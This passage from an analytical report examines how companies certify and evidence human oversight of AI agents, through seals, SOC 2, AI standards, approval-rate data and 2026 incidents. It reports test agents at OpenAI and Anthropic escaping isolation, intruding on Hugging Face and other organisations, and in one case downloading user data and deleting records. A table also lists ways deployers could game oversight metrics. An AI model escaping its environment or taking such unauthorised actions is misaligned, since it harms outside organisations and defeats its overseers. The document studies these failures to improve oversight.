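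A company that answers "yes, we use multi-factor login" may therefore be telling the truth and still be poorly protected. The statement "a manager approves large orders" has the same weakness if the rule covers the main purchasing agent but not a second one that the marketing department set up. A useful certificate would state which agents the rule covers.

### The TRUSTe seal

The best evidence that a certificate can mislead comes from website seals. TRUSTe sold a seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using a list of about half a million popular websites.

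Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, to find out which sites deserved trust. SiteAdvisor gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman applied the same ratings to BBBOnLine, a stricter privacy seal.

| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy |
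|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, which resembles the badly chosen certificate in the earlier arithmetic.

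One possible explanation is that sites with seals tend to be more complex and so have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with web forms or downloads, and the difference remained statistically significant. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's rules covered a site's privacy policy and its handling of complaints, but didn't restrict what software it offered or how much email it sent, so a site could send its users a lot of junk mail and still comply. Edelman replied that users seem to treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. Suppliers could similarly mistake a SOC 2 report's opinion on security for an opinion on human approval.

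Edelman blamed weak checks and poor incentives. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments and on complaints from users. Sites paid it up to $7,999 a year, so it lost money when it refused or expelled one. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and had not required a member to change anything in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. When Edelman applied current ratings to old membership lists, the share of members rated untrustworthy rose from none of 28 sites in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The lists include less popular sites, which may be why the 2006 figure is below 5.4%.

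TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site can improve to get the seal and still be worse than the average site that never applied.

The evidence for the stricter seal is weaker than it looks. At the average rate, about seven of the 287 BBBOnLine sites would have been untrustworthy, so finding only three could be luck. The seal's advantage also disappeared when Edelman looked only at the more complex sites. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which ran its own checks, and this created a backlog. It later closed the programme to new applicants. A marketplace that wants thorough checks of its members' oversight may likewise have to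 choose between keeping its scheme small and making its checks less strict.

In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took action against TRUSTe. The company had told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year. According to the FTC, it skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 per skipped check. Such a small penalty, years later, would hardly deter a certifier that saves more than $200 on each check it skips.

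### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 audits and similar checks. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claims to work for a former customer accused the company of supplying fake compliance to hundreds of customers (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026).

Neither side disputes that there was a leak. Delve left a spreadsheet with links to customers' draft audit reports open to the public, and its chief executive blamed human error in an email that deepdelver reprints. Delve also acknowledges giving customers draft reports and ready-made templates for documents such as board minutes.

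The serious allegations from deepdelver are that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before the auditors had seen any evidence, and that the audit firms signed whatever they received. The writer also accuses Delve of inventing evidence, such as records of training that employees never did.

To support this, deepdelver analysed 494 leaked SOC 2 drafts and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. This repetition alone proves little. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that overlap is normal because customers adopt standard sets of controls.

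The 259 Type 2 drafts are harder to explain, because all of them stated that the auditor couldn't test one control as the customer had made no significant changes to key people or roles during the period. Even if each customer had a 90% chance of making no such change, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about one in 700 billion. If the drafts are genuine, this conclusion almost certainly came from a template and not from examining each customer.

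But the reports were drafts. Delve says that it doesn't issue reports, and that licensed auditors test the controls independently before they issue the final versions. The drafts can't show whether the auditors did this, which is the central question.

Delve's later reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was partly an apology. Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free repeat audits, and halted any automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots, and that the evidence pointed to an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal data.

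Some of Delve's partners acted before there was a finding. The start-up investor Y Combinator dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names three customers that said they were moving to rival platforms. In December 2026, AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page still carried a notice that AICPA was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. The notice doesn't name Delve or report any conclusions.

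Whatever the truth about Delve, its business shows how the incentives in this market can go wrong. According to the posts, Delve cut its price for the writer's company from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with a second certification and a security test included. A buyer who mainly wants a quick pass has little reason to pay for a thorough audit. The factories in Gujarat chose cheap auditors under similar conditions.

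According to the posts, many large companies that bought from these customers apparently ticked a box without opening the report. Others asked for the documents behind it, such as the security test results, and the author's company lost several deals because it couldn't produce them. This is one anonymous account, but it supports the earlier suggestion that suppliers should check the approvals behind a few past orders. A supplier that collects reports from many companies could also use software to search them for identical test results.

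A supplier has its own reasons to ask how an organisation's AI agents are overseen. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may be liable themselves if they relied on flawed certificates.

### Certificates for AI agents

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. Its list of controls includes monitoring AI systems and keeping logs, and an organisation must justify any control it leaves out. Its guidance discusses human oversight, but the standard doesn't set approval limits or specify which actions need a person's approval. An organisation could let its purchasing agent spend $50,000 without a person's approval and still meet the standard, if it documented that decision well.

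AIUC-1 is a private standard written specifically for agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). *Response to Consultation*, which AIUC sent to an international body of financial regulators in July 2026, includes the standard's requirements. Companies should restrict an agent to approved tools, cap its transactions, log its actions, and set up alerts for attempts to exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is an optional supplementary measure, and the requirements to flag risky outputs for human review and to let users intervene are also optional. A purchasing agent could therefore be certified even if no person ever approved an order.

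| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Only if the company includes it as a control | Guidance on oversight, but no fixed rule | Optional |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring, plus whatever the company includes for its agents | Monitoring and logs, unless the company justifies leaving them out | Logs, and alerts when an agent exceeds its authority |
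| Who tests | An independent accounting firm | A certification body | Accredited auditors check controls; AIUC runs technical tests |
| How often | Usually every year | A visit every year, full audit every three years | Technical tests every three months, reassessment every year |
| Who pays | The company under examination | The company under examination | Normally the company under examination |
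| What a counterparty may read | The full report, if the company agrees | The certificate and its scope, but rarely the audit report | The certificate, with no general right to the assessment behind it |

The quarterly tests are AIUC-1's main strength, because testers try to make the agent do things it shouldn't. An accountant who samples last year's orders sees only situations that happened to arise that year. A tester could lower the agent's limit halfway through a negotiation and check whether it detects the change, which would have exposed the fault in the server purchase. But under the standard, the detailed scope of the tests depends on a company's own list of risks, so a certificate doesn't prove that anyone ran this test.

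AIUC-1 also tells companies to limit what they publish about system configurations, in case the details help attackers. This fits the argument for keeping exact approval limits private. It also means that counterparties have to trust the certificate, since they can't compare it with the settings.

AIUC itself warned the regulators that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular customer has configured the product properly. It recommends assessing the system as the customer uses it, including its approval points, and recording how often people override it. AIUC lists counterparties among the readers of such evidence, but says they need a different level of detail from auditors or directors. It would treat a change to an approval threshold as a reason to reassess the affected controls. In the server purchase, the correction to $10,000 would have triggered such a reassessment, though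 perhaps not before the agent closed the deal.

AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, and its business includes insurance against failures by AI agents. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent properly, which TRUSTe never had. But a company that earns money from both certificates and policies also gains when more customers qualify, and it has less to lose from a lenient test if other insurers pay the claims. A supplier should ask who bears the loss when a certified agent fails.

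Software companies are already building the standard into their products. Credo AI, which sells tools for managing AI risks, announced in September 2026 that it had added AIUC-1 to its platform. Such tools can make it cheaper to collect evidence, which should lead more companies to seek certificates. They also make it important that the auditor writes the conclusions, not the software that prepares the evidence.

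### What happens when a statement about controls is false

Public authorities can punish false claims about safeguards, but they mostly act for consumers. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and related companies over the Grok chatbot, accusing them of telling users that their safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who hadn't consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment. The courts haven't decided either case. A server supplier that believed a false claim about approvals would normally have to bring its own case.

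Insurers have a more immediate remedy. In 2022, International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance. Its chief executive signed a form stating that the company used multi-factor login for administrators and remote access. Travelers issued the policy, and in May criminals attacked the company with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

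Travelers investigated and concluded that the company had used multi-factor login only to protect its firewall. In July, Travelers sued to rescind the policy, which would cancel it as if it had never existed. The company agreed the following month, so it had no cover for the attack. Because the case ended by agreement, no court decided whether the chief executive had known the statement was false. Insurers can often rescind a policy even over an honest mistake if it was important enough, though the rules vary between US states.

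Travelers was in a strong position partly because the form included a specific question. Its position would have been weaker if the company had only stated that it "takes login security seriously". A supplier should likewise ask a buyer to confirm something the supplier can later check, such as "A manager approves every order above $10,000 before our agent accepts it, and we will show you the record on request."

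Travelers also still held the money, so rescission let it avoid paying a claim. A supplier that discovers a false statement has usually shipped the servers already. It would be better protected by taking a deposit or asking for the approval record before shipping.

As far as its lawsuit shows, Travelers checked the answer only after the attack. A false answer from a company that is never attacked might never come to light. But the penalty grows with the harm, because the company loses its cover when it needs it. A supplier could copy this by offering buyers better credit terms in return for a signed statement about approvals, with the whole balance due at once if the statement proves false, though this would work only while the buyer could still pay.

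## Approval records and incident reports from working agents

A buyer could sign the statement "A manager approves every order above $10,000" in good faith, even if the manager clicks "approve" on everything without reading it. To find out how often that happens, a supplier would need records of how people respond to approval requests. The best public figures come from programmers who use AI agents to write code, a fairly different setting from a contract between two companies.

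### Approval requests in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked by default for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These figures cover interactive sessions by users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Someone who knew only the default setting would have expected a person to check every step, even in the sessions that ran without approvals.

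Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, but acknowledges that they may also have been attempting harder tasks that needed more correction. Either way, the approval rule was a poor description of how they oversaw the agent.

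The same study examined nearly a million actions by agents that used Anthropic's models through its public interface. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, where oversight probably matters more. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, but Anthropic couldn't see reviews that took place later in its customers' own systems. So even the model's supplier can't tell a counterparty how a particular customer oversees its agent.

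These averages are also weak evidence about purchasing. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and code is easier to test than a contract. Finance and e-commerce accounted for no more than a few per cent each, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

### Nominal approval

Users accept nearly all the approval requests they do get. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier acceptance rate of 93% for Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97%. These rates could reflect nominal approval, in which a person accepts nearly everything without assessing it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the high acceptance rate to "approval fatigue", which is much the same problem as the DRCF's "consent fatigue".

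To test how closely people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

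The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than a manager who is spending her employer's money. They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, so it had an interest in the result. But even a manager who caught three times as many dangerous requests as the testers did would still miss more than half of them.

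A procurement manager's job may suit careful review better than a programmer's. Programmers can face hundreds of requests a day, often in the middle of other work, whereas a manager might see only a few large orders. Reading a purchase order is also probably more like reading a plan than approving a command, and Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they catch mistakes.

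On 14 August 2026, the automated check became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, though users who had chosen their own setting kept it. If a company on one of those plans had relied on the earlier default and published the statement "A person approves every command our coding agent runs", Anthropic's change would have made that statement false. An oversight statement should therefore specify whether a person or a program gives the approval.

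A supplier's agent may not be safer when a person approves its actions than when an automated check does. Anthropic studied real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to either group, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

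### Why approval rates are ambiguous

An approval rate of 97% could mean that the agent rarely proposes anything bad or that nobody is reading the requests. The table shows three hypothetical managers who each receive 1,000 orders. The careful manager and the half-attentive one reject only faulty orders.

| Agent and manager | Faulty orders submitted | Faulty orders caught | Approval rate | Faulty orders that go out |
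|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful manager | 20 | 18 | 98.2% | 2 |
| Good agent, manager who rejects 18 orders at random | 20 | Probably none | 98.2% | About 20 |
| Poor agent, half-attentive manager | 200 | 100 | 90% | 100 |

The careful manager and the one who rejects orders at random have the same approval rate. The half-attentive manager looks the strictest, but lets through 50 times as many faulty orders as the careful one. A supplier can't rank these managers without knowing how many of the orders were faulty. Planted errors avoid this problem because whoever plants them knows the right answer, so the experiment with testers is more informative than the 97% figure.

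Approval rates also leave out every action that never reached a person. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests. A buyer could similarly report that its manager rejects 10% of the orders she sees, while most of its spending is on orders too small to need her approval.

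### Measuring oversight at Singapore's checkpoints

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched a governance framework for AI agents, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as guidance for organisations. According to FutureCIO, the framework recommends limiting agents' autonomy and access to tools, and setting "significant checkpoints" at which a person must give approval. Fintech News Singapore reports that the agency behind the framework also warns of automation bias, in which people trust a system too much because it has been reliable. This makes checkpoints hard to maintain, because people are likely to check an agent less carefully as it performs better.

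Override rates and response times may give some sign of automation bias, which a list of checkpoints can't reveal. Reid and colleagues proposed both measures for internal use. The table shows how a deployer could game these and three related measures, and who could reasonably see the results.

| Measure | Possible sign of nominal approval | How a deployer could game it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
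| Override rate: the share of requests that people reject or change | Close to zero for months | Have the agent submit some obviously bad orders for the manager to reject | Suppliers as a range, an auditor in full |
| Response time: from opening a request to deciding | A few seconds for a long order | Leave requests open on the screen before approving them | An auditor |
| Requests per approver per day | More than anyone could read | List approvers who never review anything | An auditor |
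| Share of spending that no person approved | High or rising | Approve a vague annual budget and count everything under it | Suppliers as a range |
| Planted errors caught | Low or falling | Plant obvious errors, or warn the approvers | Suppliers, if an outsider ran the test |

Each figure is easy to fake on its own, but an auditor can check them against each other. An approver who decided 400 requests in an eight-hour day had an average of at most 72 seconds for each, even if the log shows an average response time of four minutes because she left several requests open at once. Approval receipts could supply some of the times needed for this comparison.

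Suppliers need less detail than the auditor, and a dishonest supplier could use response times to choose when to send an inflated invoice. If suppliers offered better terms to buyers with high override rates, managers would have a reason to reject good orders, and honest suppliers would have to wait for their money.

### Agents that left their test environments

Approval statistics also can't show what happens when an agent escapes its controls completely. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The incidents show how long an affected organisation can wait to hear from the company responsible. They don't show how often a purchasing agent would cause harm, because both companies were measuring their models' hacking abilities and had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

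| Who was affected | When | Who noticed | When the developer told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, before OpenAI | 20 July |
| Users of several other online services | July | OpenAI, during its investigation | OpenAI was still notifying service owners on 28 July |
| Three organisations reached by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic was still trying to reach one on 30 July |
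| Outside parties in a fourth Anthropic case | January | Anthropic, in August | By September |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but could not identify the model. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and they told Hugging Face that day.

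OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its public statement that the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the affected parties included a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. The review missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while collecting files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as these four.

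### Whether advance disclosure could have helped

If OpenAI had told Hugging Face in June how it oversaw its test agents, it would probably have said that the agents ran in isolation, that software monitored them and that staff could stop a test. The claim about isolation would already have been wrong. Agents had reached the internet in May, and one internal team had noticed instances of this, according to OpenAI. Whoever wrote the disclosure might not have known.

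The statements about monitoring and stop authority would have been accurate but not much use. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and staff investigated and decided they didn't need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected software offline. OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. It now accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face could not have predicted these decisions from a list of controls. A history of earlier alerts and staff's responses would have been better evidence, but much more sensitive.

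Disclosure would have helped the organisations that Anthropic's models reached even less. Anthropic and the company that built the tests both believed that the models had no internet access, so an honest disclosure would have repeated that mistake. There is also no sign that the affected organisations had dealings with Anthropic's test agents before the incidents, so neither side would have had a reason to offer or request a disclosure.

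An incident contact at OpenAI might have helped Hugging Face a little. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI system. If OpenAI had told its suppliers which names its test systems used and whom to call about them, Hugging Face might have made the connection a few days earlier. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion, so the main benefit would have been a faster investigation.

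The contact also has to be at the organisation running the agent. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). An organisation that traced those actions to the model might have called Anthropic instead of the institute, which was running the test.

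Promising to notify affected organisations quickly would have made little difference. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic sent its first notices three days after identifying the incidents. Most of the delay came earlier, because nobody noticed the problem for about three months in the earliest of Anthropic's first three cases and about seven months in the January case. A commitment to search the logs every month would probably have helped more than a deadline for notification.

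Outsiders can also look for weaknesses before an incident. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report finding gaps in OpenAI's monitoring after the company gave them access to its code and staff. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring.

### What records add, and how selection biases them

Operating records can show how often practice matched the written configuration, much as the tests in a Type 2 audit do. They can also reveal facts that the deployer would not have thought to disclose. In the server purchase, an auditor with a good log could have found that the agent last checked its limit several days before closing the deal.

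Deployers can still choose which records to show. Suppose a buyer's managers catch 70% of planted errors on average, and the buyer tests them with 20 errors every month. The chance of catching at least 18 in any one test is about 3.5%, but the chance of doing so at least once in a year is about 35%. A buyer that publishes only its best month could advertise a score of 90% without falsifying any results. To prevent this, a contract could fix the test and the reporting period in advance and require the buyer to report every result.

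Incident reports have a different bias, because a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. If suppliers avoid every buyer that discloses an incident, they will favour buyers that don't search their logs. A supplier would do better to ask how the buyer searched, how many records it covered and who checked the search. A report of "no incidents" is much stronger evidence from a buyer that has examined every order than from one that has waited for complaints.

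First reports can also be incomplete, even when a company publishes them voluntarily. In July, Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained access to a company's database containing several hundred rows of data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also said it was no longer confident that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A supplier that had read only the July report would have underestimated both the damage and the problem with the models. Contracts that require incident reports should therefore also require updates to them.

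The problem remains if the company uses an outside assessor but controls what the assessor may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI is speeding up research, is an example from another subject. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on it, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A supplier that relies on an auditor's summary of approval records could insist on the same right for the auditor, so that the supplier at least knows when the buyer has withheld the most important results.
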